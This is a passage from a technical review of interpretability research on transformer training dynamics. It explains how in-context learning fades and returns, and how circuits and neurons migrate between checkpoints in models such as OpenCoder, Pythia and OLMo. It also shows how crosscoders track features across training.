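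The loss multiplies the errors of the two strategies, so reducing either error lowers the loss. The constant μ makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run, because some loss remains even when a, b and c are perfect. The last term penalises the model for keeping both a and d, with a strength set by α. The model learns d more slowly than a because d has 160 entries and a has only 20.

In simulations, a, b and c form quickly and in-context learning error drops. Then d grows, a shrinks back to zero, and b and c remain. If μ is zero, the faster strategy takes over and stays. In the toy model, the slower strategy also worsened briefly while the faster one was forming. The researchers had not noticed this in the transformer, but found it there when they looked again.

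The researchers also ruled out two simpler explanations. In-context learning is not a necessary step towards the later strategy, because preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token blocked in-context learning but hardly affected the later strategy. The later strategy also did not depend on a few heads that happened to start close to the right solution. When the researchers disabled the three first-layer heads that had supported it and retrained from the same starting weights, the strategy still emerged after a small delay.

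According to the toy model, in-context learning would persist if it worked as well as the competing mechanism in the long run. One disadvantage of in-context learning was that it had to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, whereas a character's label never varied. The researchers therefore made the matching image in the context identical to the query. In-context learning then emerged and stayed, and accuracy on the flip evaluator approached 1. The same change worked in 12-layer models with MLP layers, although in-context learning had not completely faded in those models without the change either, because fading takes much longer at that size.

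A lost ability can also come back without any change in the data. When the researchers added MLP layers to the two-layer model and used five images per character, in-context learning disappeared and later returned. They therefore avoided conclusions about the final state that such models reach in training.

### Loss against complexity

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They propose that training first finds a simple solution and later a more accurate but more complex one. In their experiments, each sequence contained up to 16 examples of a linear rule, y = t · x plus noise, where x is a list of eight numbers. The vector t, called the task, came from a fixed list of M tasks.

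A model can solve this with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates t from the examples in the sequence and works for any task. It can instead memorise the list of M training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples well. The second method is more accurate on the training tasks but worse on new ones.

For transformers trained on 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the models specialised in their training tasks. Those trained on 362 or more tasks settled on ridge regression for the rest of training.

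The explanation borrows from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution after n examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n · ℓ + λ · log n

Here ℓ is the solution's loss and λ is its local learning coefficient, which measures complexity by how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. If the loss near a solution is w₁² + w₂², changing either weight raises the loss, and the coefficient is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value, and the coefficient is 1/2. Solutions with many such free directions count as simple, however many weights the network has.

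Researchers can't calculate the coefficient exactly for a transformer. They estimate it by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones, favoring those with low loss, and measuring how much their average loss exceeds that of the trained weights. A larger difference means a higher coefficient. Refined versions of the coefficient, restricted to particular components or kinds of data, can help detect such changes during training.

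Suppose that memorising the list lowers the loss by 0.01 compared with ridge regression, but raises the coefficient by 20. The balance between them then depends on n:

| Examples (n) | Gain from lower loss (0.01 · n) | Cost of complexity (20 · log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 |

Memorising becomes preferable to ridge regression after about 20,000 examples. With more tasks on the list, memorising has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks, so the switch should come later.

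The measurements partly support this. As M grew, the difference in loss between the two solutions shrank, and the estimated coefficient of the memorising transformers rose above that of ridge regression at around the point where the temporary phase began to appear. But beyond 32 tasks the coefficient unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because those transformers only partly implemented the memorising solution. The theory also predicts that transformers should always end up memorising, but with many tasks they never did. Carroll and colleagues say the reason may be limited capacity, insufficient training, or a real difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

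Their analysis describes the models' outputs and overall complexity, not their circuits. It may explain when a model stops behaving like ridge regression, but it can't show whether the model reuses, hides or erases the components that implemented ridge regression.

### Weights under unequal pressure

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) treat in-context learning and memorisation as separate circuits whose logits are added together. In their one-layer transformer, an attention head copies labels from the context while an MLP memorises them. The circuits affect each other only because one has less left to learn when the other already gives the right answers.

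Once in-context learning has formed, the loss in their simplified model is approximately

L ≈ c · e^(−w) + r · w²/2

where w is the strength of the in-context circuit, c shrinks as the MLP memorises more labels, and r is the strength of an L2 penalty on w. Setting the derivative to zero gives w · e^w = c/r. If c/r is 1,000, the best value of w is about 5.2. It drops to 1.7 when c/r is 10, and to 0.09 when c/r is 0.1. The penalty therefore gradually removes the in-context circuit as memorisation makes it unnecessary. Without the penalty, w keeps growing ever more slowly and the ability stays.

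Nguyen and Reddy derived a relation between the losses of the two strategies during this decline, and their transformer's losses followed it closely. In-context learning faded in their transformer only when the attention head had a heavier penalty than the MLP. That fits one result from Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, where weight decay slowed the fading when applied to the MLP layers but not when applied to the attention layers. It can't explain why in-context learning also faded in those experiments without any penalty. Nguyen and Reddy point out that the effects of a single penalty on several circuits are hard to separate in more complex models.

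The same loss of behaviour can have different internal causes. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the in-context circuit shrinks away, whereas in the two-layer model half of it changes function. This may be due to the architecture, since an MLP can memorise labels without using the attention head, but a model without MLP layers must implement both strategies in its attention heads.

### The reverse transition

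Memorised strategies can also give way to in-context learning. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares in-context learning to traits that develop in response to the environment, and in-weights learning to genetically fixed traits. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet only if they detect chemicals released by predators, so the same genes can produce different bodies. Such flexibility is useful when conditions change and reliable cues are available. In a stable environment, selection can instead fix a trait so that it develops without the cue.

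The researchers varied how long the right answers stayed the same during training and how reliable the in-context examples were. As in the comparison, stable answers favoured in-weights learning, while changing answers with reliable examples favoured in-context learning.

These conditions didn't determine which strategy came first. On Omniglot characters with stable labels, models began with in-context learning and moved towards memorised labels. On sine waves whose height and position changed gradually during training, models first predicted points using an approximation stored in the weights and only later used the examples in the context.

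Ku and colleagues explain the order by how hard each strategy is to learn. They measured difficulty by adding up a model's loss over an entire training run on data that strongly favoured one strategy. In-context learning had the lower total loss for the characters, where it takes only a simple match, and the higher for the sine waves, where the model has to fit a curve to the examples. In both cases, the strategy with the lower total loss came first.

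They then tested this explanation by making memorisation easier. When they reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, models first used memorised labels and later switched to in-context learning, the reverse of the usual order. This is good evidence that how hard each strategy is to learn affects which one appears first, though it does not identify the components that change.

One result from Ku and colleagues seems to conflict with the 2023 findings. When labels were perfectly stable and examples perfectly reliable, the models still relied mainly on in-context learning at the end of training. Ku and colleagues suggest that keeping the ability has little downside for a transformer, or that memorising all the labels is too hard. Training may instead have been too short. It lasted 50,000 steps, while in-context learning in the 2023 experiments had not yet peaked after 500,000.

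### Fading without circuits

In all these accounts, one solution replaces a distinct other. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general solution can instead be an unfinished version of the memorising one. They studied the linear regression task with kernel regression, which predicts from fixed measures of similarity between inputs. It learns no features, so it can't form circuits.

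Kernel regression learns simple parts of a function before complicated ones. With few training sequences, it learns only the average of the training tasks. With more, it learns terms up to the third degree, which approximate ridge regression and work well on new tasks. With even more, it adds higher-degree terms that move its predictions towards the nearest training task. Its error on new tasks therefore falls, then rises. Experiments matched the predicted curves up to 50,000 training sequences, and the theory extends them to a trillion.

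If transformers learn in the same way, a model could stop generalising without losing anything, because it would keep the simple terms and add others. Turnbull and Simon tested part of this in transformers by choosing training tasks without the statistical irregularities that the higher-degree terms depend on. Memorisation started much later with the same number of tasks. This does not overturn the grafting result, which came from a different task and directly showed that the first layer had changed its role.

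### Quiet features

Some internal structures appear before they have any visible effect, then seem to disappear once performance improves. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and searching a graph. On several tasks, the loss barely improved over a large range of training compute and then dropped sharply.

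Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to look for intermediate results that a standard algorithm would need, such as the carry in addition. The probes could read some of these before the loss dropped, and the researchers call those quiet features. With even more training compute, many of them became harder to read again. The researchers suggest the models may have switched to other representations, but did not investigate this.

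The decline appeared across separate models of the same size trained with different amounts of compute, so it is only indirect evidence that any one network had a feature and then lost it. Following features through a single run avoids this problem, and researchers have done this for features that vanish during language-model pretraining.

Ablation, however, showed that the carry still mattered in a model already past the sharp drop. The model added 16-bit numbers almost perfectly. Removing the carry direction found by the probe raised its test loss from nearly zero to 0.031, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing the direction for the next input digit, which a probe could also read, made no difference.

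### Ungrokking

Memorisation can also replace a general solution when a model continues training on only some of the same examples. This reverses grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and much later learns to solve new ones. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call the reversal ungrokking. They trained models on complete datasets for tasks such as modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) until accuracy reached 100 percent, then continued for 100,000 steps on only a subset of the examples.

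They argue that a memorising circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, while a general circuit works for any number of examples. Below a critical dataset size, memorising needs smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. In the experiments, test accuracy did fall on small subsets, but it fell smoothly as the subsets shrank, ending at about 70 percent with 800 to 1,000 examples.

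In a run that used one dataset from the start, a model needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. So the outcome depends on what the model learned earlier as well as on how much data it has now. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is too simple, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits form. Test accuracy also can't show whether the general circuit shrank or stayed in place but was outweighed by a stronger memorising one.

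Ungrokking fits a broader pattern in which models tend to rely more on memorisation when there is less to memorise. In-context learning faded faster when the training data had fewer characters, and regression models stopped using ridge regression only when there were few training tasks. Mechanisms like these are therefore more likely to disappear during long training on a small, repeated dataset than during a single pass through varied text.

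### From small models to large ones

The fading is easy to reproduce in small models. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) reports it in a one-layer transformer. It also occurred in the 2023 experiments when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models. But those sequences were still lists of items and labels, and the researchers did not train any large language models.

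Ordinary text should slow the fading because it contains a huge number of different words, most of them rare, and both properties delayed the decline in the Omniglot experiments. Many developers also use weight decay, which may help preserve in-context learning. But they often train small models for much longer than is optimal for their size, because small models are cheaper to run. Singh and colleagues warn that this could eventually erode in-context learning without anyone noticing.

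The induction example from ordinary text also resembles the setup in which the ability persisted. When "Tobias" comes up again, it is the same token as before, and the match is exact. The surname that follows varies between documents, so the weights can't store one answer for all of them. Induction is more likely to fade on a famous full name, because the same surname follows nearly every time and the model can memorise the pair. A test for fading in a language model should therefore include texts that contradict a memorised pair, as the flip evaluator does. If the test used only familiar names, the score could stay high after the model had stopped relying on the context.

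The details of the mechanism are less likely to carry over than the fading itself. The two-layer model had only 16 heads, and even at that size, adding MLP layers sometimes changed how training unfolded. Nguyen and Reddy caution that larger models may contain many more circuits, and that memorisation and generalisation are hard to separate in natural tasks.

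## Functions that move to other components

In the Omniglot experiments, in-context learning faded because another strategy replaced it. Training can also preserve a function but move it to other components. If ablating the heads that once completed "Tobias" with "Wren" no longer has any effect, the circuit may have disappeared or moved, and only repeating the search can find any new heads.

### The neurons behind 169 pieces of Python

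Wilam followed a migration in OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code, across 35 checkpoints. They run from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens of pretraining, all at the same learning rate. Wilam tracked 169 constructs, which are named pieces of Python such as the keyword "for", the function "len" or a list comprehension.

For each construct, Wilam generated prompts in which the construct's token plays its proper role, such as "for" at the start of a loop, and prompts in which the same token occurs elsewhere, such as in a comment. A neuron's score is its average activation on the first kind of prompt minus its average on the second, in units of the neuron's ordinary variation. The subtraction removes any response to the word itself. The model has 147,456 neurons in its MLP layers, and Wilam calls the 5 percent with the highest scores the construct's carriers, so each construct has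 7,373 carriers at every checkpoint.

Even within one trained checkpoint, about 16 percent of the carriers differ between Wilam's two sets of prompts (an overlap of 0.84). Wilam subtracts this amount when measuring turnover between checkpoints. The overlap is 0.28 in an untrained model and 0.05 for two random sets of neurons. The two sets of prompts use the same eight code skeletons for each construct and differ only in the surrounding code, so 16 percent may be a somewhat low estimate of the noise.

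### Stable behaviour, changing neurons

For 16 of the constructs, Python's grammar largely determines the next token at certain positions, such as the colon after "for x in y". The model finished learning to predict these tokens early. Over the last 96 percent of training, from 84 billion tokens onwards, the loss on them stayed flat in 20 of 24 series of measurements and rose in the other four. Under the strictest definition of "flat" that Wilam tried, the loss rose in 14 of the 24.

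Wilam then removed the carriers of each construct and measured how much more the loss rose than when the same number of random neurons were removed. The results are in nats, the natural-log unit of loss. An increase of 0.40 nats means the probability of the right token falls by about a third.

| Neurons removed | Tokens seen by the model | Median extra loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current carriers | 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats | 0.02 to 0.14 |
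| Current carriers | 84 billion | 0.25 nats | 0.03 to 0.66 |
| Current carriers | 2.03 trillion | 0.40 nats | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Carriers from 84 billion tokens | 2.03 trillion | 0.14 nats | −0.01 to 0.42 |

The model came to rely more on its current carriers, while its behaviour hardly changed. This increase is less certain than the reliance itself, because the intervals overlap a lot. Reliance was above zero for 14 of the 16 constructs at the end.

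The last row shows how migration can be mistaken for dissolution. Only 14 percent of the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end, and removing the old set did not do detectably more damage than removing a random one. Yet the loss was still at its floor, and linear probes could read the constructs from the activations with a median accuracy above 99 percent. A researcher who checked only the old list might wrongly conclude that the model no longer had a mechanism for loops.

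The interval for the old carriers reaches 0.42 nats, so they may still have contributed something. Comparing them directly with the current carriers is more informative than testing them against random sets. For 11 of the 14 constructs with an old set to test, removing the old set did less damage than removing the current one, with a median difference of 0.28 nats.

The strength of the neurons' raw response to a construct would also have been misleading. It shrank during training for 148 of the 169 constructs, which could look like weakening. When Wilam measured the response relative to each neuron's ordinary variation, it grew for 144 of them, because that variation had shrunk.

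To compare turnover at different stages of training, Wilam used pairs of checkpoints at fixed distances. Otherwise the components carrying a function would seem to change faster late in training, only because the saved checkpoints are further apart then.

| Distance between checkpoints | Turnover beyond noise, around 84 billion tokens | Turnover beyond noise, latest available pair |
|---|---|---|
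| 1,000 steps | 0.19 | – |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The change slowed throughout training but never stopped for any of the 169 constructs. At the first checkpoint, 1,000 steps had produced a turnover of 0.54 beyond noise. At the end, the turnover across 20,000 to 30,000 steps was still about twice the noise level.

### Testing whether the method could detect settling

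Before looking at the data, Wilam predicted that most sets of carriers would settle at some point. The finding that none did is informative only if the method would have detected a set that had settled.

The original rule counted a construct as settled once the share of carriers it kept from one checkpoint to a later one rose above a threshold, usually 70 percent, and stayed there. It wrongly counted twelve constructs as settled at 1.527 trillion tokens. Near the end of training, no distant later checkpoint was available for comparison, so the rule used a closer one, and sets of carriers always look more stable over shorter distances. From the 1.527-trillion-token checkpoint, one construct kept 61 percent of its carriers when the later checkpoint had seen 1.56 times as many tokens, and 72 percent when it had seen 1.25 times as many.

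Wilam corrected the rule to require agreement between two ways of choosing the later checkpoint and at least two further checkpoints after the threshold was crossed. The corrected rule found no settled constructs. To find out how sensitive it was, Wilam planted artificial cases in the data:

1. Take the measured turnover of a real construct across the checkpoints.
2. Choose a date and alter the later values so that the carriers stop changing, either at once or gradually, with noise copied from other constructs.
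3. Apply the rule to the altered series and record whether it detects the settling.
4. Repeat this 338 times for each of five dates and both kinds of settling, and run the rule on unaltered series to count false alarms.

The rule detected at least 99 percent of abrupt settlings at every date from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, with no false alarms. It detected gradual settlings equally well if they began by 500 billion tokens, but it missed all those that began at 1 trillion or later, because they were still under way when training ended. The result therefore rules out any construct having settled abruptly between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens or gradually in the first quarter of training, but some sets could have been slowly settling near the end.

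This kind of test would be useful in any study that reports no change. Some doubt remains here because Wilam corrected the rule after seeing the data and tested it on the same series. Testing the corrected rule on a second model would be a better check.

### Neurons that leave and come back

Neurons that drop out of a construct's set often return. Wilam counted about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, and the neuron later returned to the same construct's set in 57 percent of them. Among comparison neurons outside the set at the same moment, only 17 percent later entered it. Half of the absences lasted no more than 10,000 steps.

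Some of this difference is expected, because a neuron that has just left usually still responds more strongly than most neurons outside the group. About a third of the neurons that left were still in the top 10 percent. Measurement noise is a less likely explanation. In 92.5 percent of departures, the neuron's score fell by more than the difference between the two sets of prompts, and these neurons also returned at about three times the comparison rate.

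The sets as a whole never returned to an earlier state. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the most similar set was always the one at a neighbouring checkpoint, which rules out alternating between a few fixed arrangements. Wilam describes the carriers as a changing sample from a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct. A neuron's absence from one later checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that it has lost its connection to the construct.

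Why the sample keeps changing is still unclear. Drift theory predicts slower change for frequent inputs, but common constructs changed as fast as rare ones. Wilam finds most support for the idea that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that training moves the model among them, within limits that tighten over time. In the one layer Wilam checked, the weights early in training moved about 65 percent as far over 20,000 to 30,000 steps as they would in a free random walk. Late in training, the figure was 30 percent.

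As the representation changed, it also became less tied to the particular token and more to its role. An indented "for" and an unindented one are different tokens to the model. At the first checkpoint, the overlap between their carriers was 44 percent of the maximum possible given the noise, and by the end it was 59 percent.

### A grammatical circuit that changes heads

Subject-verb agreement is a similar case in ordinary English, with a circuit small enough to follow head by head. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The models came from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, and included one with a billion parameters and ten smaller ones that differ in their random starting weights and data order.

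The larger model got 99 percent of the sentence pairs right by step 2,000 and 95 percent at the end, after 143,000 steps. In between, a different attention head took over carrying the subject's number to the verb. The researchers scored each head on two tests. Ablation measured how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared without the head. Patching replaced the head's output with its output from the sentence with the other form of the subject, and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb. The table gives the lower of the two scores for each of the three main heads.

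| Training step | Head 7, layer 15 | Head 2, layer 15 | Head 7, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | below 4% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Anyone tracking only the head that led at step 2,000 would have seen its influence almost vanish. The leading head changed in six of the ten smaller models, and the top three changed in all ten.

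The neurons that process the subject's number changed less. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed both tests at 50 percent. In the larger model, this group shrank from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 83 at step 5,000 and 21 at step 18,000. The final group of 31 still included 18 of those 21. As the leading head changed, many of these neurons stayed in the computation but sent their information through the new head.

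The circuit mostly concentrated in fewer neurons rather than moving to others. Only 70 of the first 555 neurons were still in the group at step 5,000, a turnover of 87 percent, but just 13 of the 83 neurons in the group at that point were new. Turnover alone is therefore misleading, and arrivals need to be counted as well as departures.

A model can also suddenly replace the neurons behind an ability without visibly losing the ability, and an accuracy test would miss this change. In two of the smaller models, the training loss jumped. One kept its ability to make verbs agree, but none of its 12 key neurons from step 50,000 were among its 30 key neurons at the end. The other lost much of the ability, which an accuracy test would have caught, and had to relearn it. Only 1 of its 35 earlier key neurons remained in the final group.

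### The same steps with different heads

A model can keep using the same method even when the attention heads that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. A name mover copies the right name in sentences that mention two people, such as Mark and Rebecca. Late in training, the main successor head, which makes the next item in a sequence more likely (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that role just as another head took it up.

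The researchers then asked whether the indirect-object circuit still worked in the same three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and a last group, including the name movers, raises the logit of the right name or lowers that of the wrong one. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads in each role again and measured how much of the effect at that step passed through them. For example, if ablating every component that could influence the name movers reduced the logit difference by 2, and ablating the S-inhibition heads alone reduced it by 1.2, the score for that step would be 60 percent.

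These scores were generally above 50 percent and stayed fairly stable after the circuit formed, even while individual heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the main steps survived, but weaker evidence that the algorithm didn't change at all, because a head can keep the same share of the effect while computing its output differently. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help models maintain performance during such changes, but they did not test this.

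### Facts in dense and sparse models

Studies of factual recall report the highest turnover. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo-7B, in which every token passes through the same weights, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. The study used 906 pairs such as Paris and France, scored each neuron by how much its output raised the probability of the right answer, and selected the top 1 percent of neurons at each checkpoint.

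They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This is lower than the share of neurons that remain. If two sets of 100 neurons have 50 in common, half of the neurons remain, but the Jaccard similarity is 50/150, or 33 percent. For sets of equal size, a similarity of J means that a share of 2J/(1 + J) remains.

The similarity between neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo's MLP layers never exceeded 10.2 percent, which means that at most about 18 percent of the neurons remained from one checkpoint to the next. At the end, the similarity was 4.9 percent and about 9 percent of the neurons remained. In OLMoE, the similarity reached 44.2 percent, with about 61 percent of the neurons remaining. OLMoE trained for twice as many steps, but its similarity was also higher over the same steps, averaging 25.3 percent from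 step 100,000 to step 600,000, compared with 6.1 percent in OLMo.

The neurons in OLMo's changing set still mattered while they were in it. Disabling the current top 1 percent in the MLP layers reduced OLMo's factual recall by 96 percent on average, compared with 35 percent in OLMoE. Wang and colleagues did not measure the same checkpoint with two sets of facts, so some of the apparent turnover may be noise. The two models also differ in training data and in how many parameters they use for each token, so the experts may not be the only reason OLMoE was more stable.

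In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied OLMoE and two other mixture-of-experts families. During pretraining, the importance ranking of whole experts was comparatively stable, while the neurons inside them kept changing rank. The median rank correlation between neighbouring checkpoints for neurons was 0.84 to 0.94 during pretraining and above 0.99 during post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Many neurons can enter or leave the top 1 percent even when the correlation across all neurons is high, because most neurons are nowhere near the cutoff.

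Attention heads in OLMo-7B appear to change roles as well. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (*Time Course MechInterp*, 2025) traced which components contributed to the model's answers about facts such as Canada's capital, and sorted the model's 1,024 heads by how general their contribution was. The most specialised heads contributed only to answers about particular facts. The Jaccard similarity between this group in the last snapshot before the final model and the same group in the final model was only 0.2.

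That snapshot came from step 200,000, though, and the final model from about step 650,000, so the low figure compares models roughly 450,000 steps apart. The group also grew from 11 heads at the start to 99 at the end. Even if all 11 original heads had stayed, the similarity between the two groups would have been only 11/99, or 0.11. Hakimi and colleagues found the MLP layers more stable than the heads, but they treated each layer as a single component. A layer in OLMo-7B has about 11,000 neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that these can change a great deal while the layer keeps its role.

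### Components that stay

Other studies report that most components persist. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random starting weights. A neuron counted as universal if its activations closely matched those of some neuron in another copy. Their correlation had to exceed the neuron's best correlation with a randomly mixed version of the other copy's neurons by at least 0.5. About 5 percent of neurons qualified.

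More than 80 percent of these neurons were still universal 100,000 steps later, and more than 90 percent were in the last two layers. Disabling them also changed the model's predictions much more than disabling all the other neurons. But a neuron counts as universal if it has a counterpart in another model, so in principle it could change what it responds to and still be universal. Neurons that several models develop independently may also be unusually stable, so the figure may not hold for neurons in general.

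Induction heads seem to be another lasting structure. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found an induction circuit of three to six heads in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters. Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if its attention to the token that induction would copy was at least 50 times what uniform attention would give. As a control for the ablations, Xu disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers.

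In three models with about a billion active parameters, the induction and previous-token heads passed their thresholds within the first 0.3 to 2.1 percent of training. Xu also reports that searching intermediate checkpoints finds most of the final circuit after a small fraction of the training tokens. Early formation alone would be weaker evidence of persistence, because tracing heads back from a trained model misses any that dropped out.

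The threshold affects how large these circuits appear. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, three heads passed a threshold of 50 and accounted for 94 percent of the full ablation effect, but lowering the threshold to 30 doubled the circuit to six heads.

### Reconciling turnover and persistence

The distance between checkpoints explains some of the disagreement. Around 84 billion tokens into training, the same OpenCoder carriers showed a turnover beyond noise of 0.19 over 1,000 steps and 0.53 over 50,000 to 100,000 steps. The same neurons could therefore look fairly stable or mostly replaced, depending on the interval. But distance can't explain why the universal neurons in GPT-2 look so stable, because the checkpoints in that study were 100,000 steps apart.

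A neuron remains universal as long as it has a close match in another model, whatever it responds to, but it remains a carrier only while it is among the 5 percent of neurons that respond most to one construct. A neuron could therefore keep its match throughout training while moving in and out of the carriers for the "for" construct.

A stricter cutoff did not reveal a stable core of neurons. Wilam tested whether small circuits last longer because large sets include many borderline members, repeating the analysis with six cutoffs that gave sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons. Relative to the most each set could have changed, turnover was nearly the same at every size, and none of the sets settled.

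The agreement neurons may have lasted longer because Yao and colleagues chose them for their effect on the answer, whereas Wilam chose carriers for their response to the input. Many neurons can respond to a construct without much effect on the next-token prediction. But Wang and colleagues also chose neurons by their effect on the answer and found the highest turnover of all, which counts against this explanation. They combined twelve kinds of relation in one dense model, did not estimate noise, and studied facts rather than grammar, and any of these differences could explain the higher turnover. Applying all three selection methods to the same checkpoints would help separate these possible causes.

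Whether a mechanism has moved also depends on the level of description. A role such as "name mover" can persist while different heads fill it, and an MLP layer can persist while its neurons change. Following the roles can show whether a model still solves a task in the same way. A monitor that reads a fixed list of neurons works only if those neurons stay involved. In OpenCoder, such a list would have gone out of date while the behaviour stayed the same.

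To distinguish migration from a real loss, researchers can search for the components again at the later checkpoint, then ablate the old set, the new set and several random sets of the same size. If only ablating the new set impairs the function, the function has moved. The random sets are needed because a selection rule such as "the top 5 percent" always returns a full list, even when no components carry the function. Researchers can also select the components twice, using two sets of prompts, and compare the results. The two selections had an overlap of 0.84 in the trained OpenCoder, but only 0.28 in the untrained one. If a construct's representation had eroded rather than moved, its overlap should fall towards 0.28.

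## Following individual features across checkpoints

A fixed list of neurons goes out of date when a function moves to other neurons, so some researchers track features, which can keep their meaning while the neurons behind them change. Linear probes can follow a feature only if the researcher knows in advance what to look for, as in the search for quiet features such as the carry in addition. Researchers need a different method to find features that nobody has named and recognise them at a later checkpoint.

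### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Following features across checkpoints usually starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each active feature's direction by its strength and adding the results.

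Fitting one autoencoder per checkpoint and then matching their features is unreliable. Each fit starts from random weights, so feature 512 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 512 in the next. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Learning to Read Out* that dictionaries fitted from different random starts learn partly different features. If a feature has no counterpart at the next checkpoint, the model may have lost it, or the second autoencoder may have divided up the same activations differently. To limit this ambiguity, SAE-Track, a 2024 method, starts each autoencoder from the weights fitted at the previous checkpoint.

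A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, run the same text through each checkpoint c and collect the activations x_c from one layer. The crosscoder then computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_c and decoder matrix D_c, but they all share the list of feature strengths f. Feature i therefore fires on the same inputs at every checkpoint and keeps its number, while its direction d_{i,c} (column i of D_c) can differ between checkpoints. Training minimises

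L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_{i,c}‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on each active feature, proportional to its strength and the length of its direction. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero.

This makes the length of the direction, called the decoder norm, a measure of how strongly a checkpoint represents the feature. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

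r_i = ‖d_{i,2}‖ / (‖d_{i,1}‖ + ‖d_{i,2}‖)

If the norm falls from 3 to 1, r is 0.25. A value near 0 suggests that the feature has disappeared by the later checkpoint, a value near 1 suggests that it is new, and a value of 0.5 suggests no change. Some papers use a different formula under nearly the same name. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.17 for the same feature. Cutoffs from one paper therefore don't apply to another that uses a different formula.

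### From a feature's strength to its effect

A feature can be strong without mattering to the task under study, so Bayazit and colleagues also measured how much each feature helped with subject-verb agreement. They fitted dictionaries of 16,384 features to the middle layer of models with about a billion parameters from three families (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM).

Their measure starts from the model's preference for the wrong verb:

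m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when the feature is set to zero. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2 after "The keys to the cabinet", so m is −1.1. If removing a feature makes the two words equally likely, m rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.1. Removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients.

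The relative indirect effect divides the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the sum over all the checkpoints compared:

share_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

The table shows these shares for some features in a crosscoder fitted to Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

| Feature | Fires on | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1067 | The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
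| 4897 | The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 3852 | "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 11274 | Multi-word nouns, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10523 | Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 6746 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
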